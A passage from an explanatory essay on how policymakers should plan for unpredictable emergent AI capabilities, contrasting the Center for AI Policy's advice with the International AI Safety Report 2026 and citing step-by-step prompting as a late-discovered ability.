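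The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave nearly the opposite advice. Its *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* contrasts GPT-1, which could answer extremely basic questions in English, with GPT-4, which can translate Chinese, debug code and explain jokes. It tells policymakers to assume that more advanced systems will have new kinds of abilities, including dangerous ones that are mostly absent today. This argument doesn't depend on jumps, since the difference between GPT-1 and GPT-4 is just as large if every step between them was gradual. The assumption is a reasonable default for planning, but it doesn't help a government work out which dangerous abilities to expect or when.

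The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers published in February 2026, is more careful. It states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily, that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are, and that nobody yet knows whether new forecasting methods will help.

Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models rather than an increase in their size, so it is an example of an ability that people discovered late. Forecasts based on scale alone would have missed it, even with a smooth metric.

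The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns policymakers against both underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may never have practical uses. It recommends contingency plans for scenarios ranging from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Governments can make such plans without settling whether the jumps of 2022 were real.
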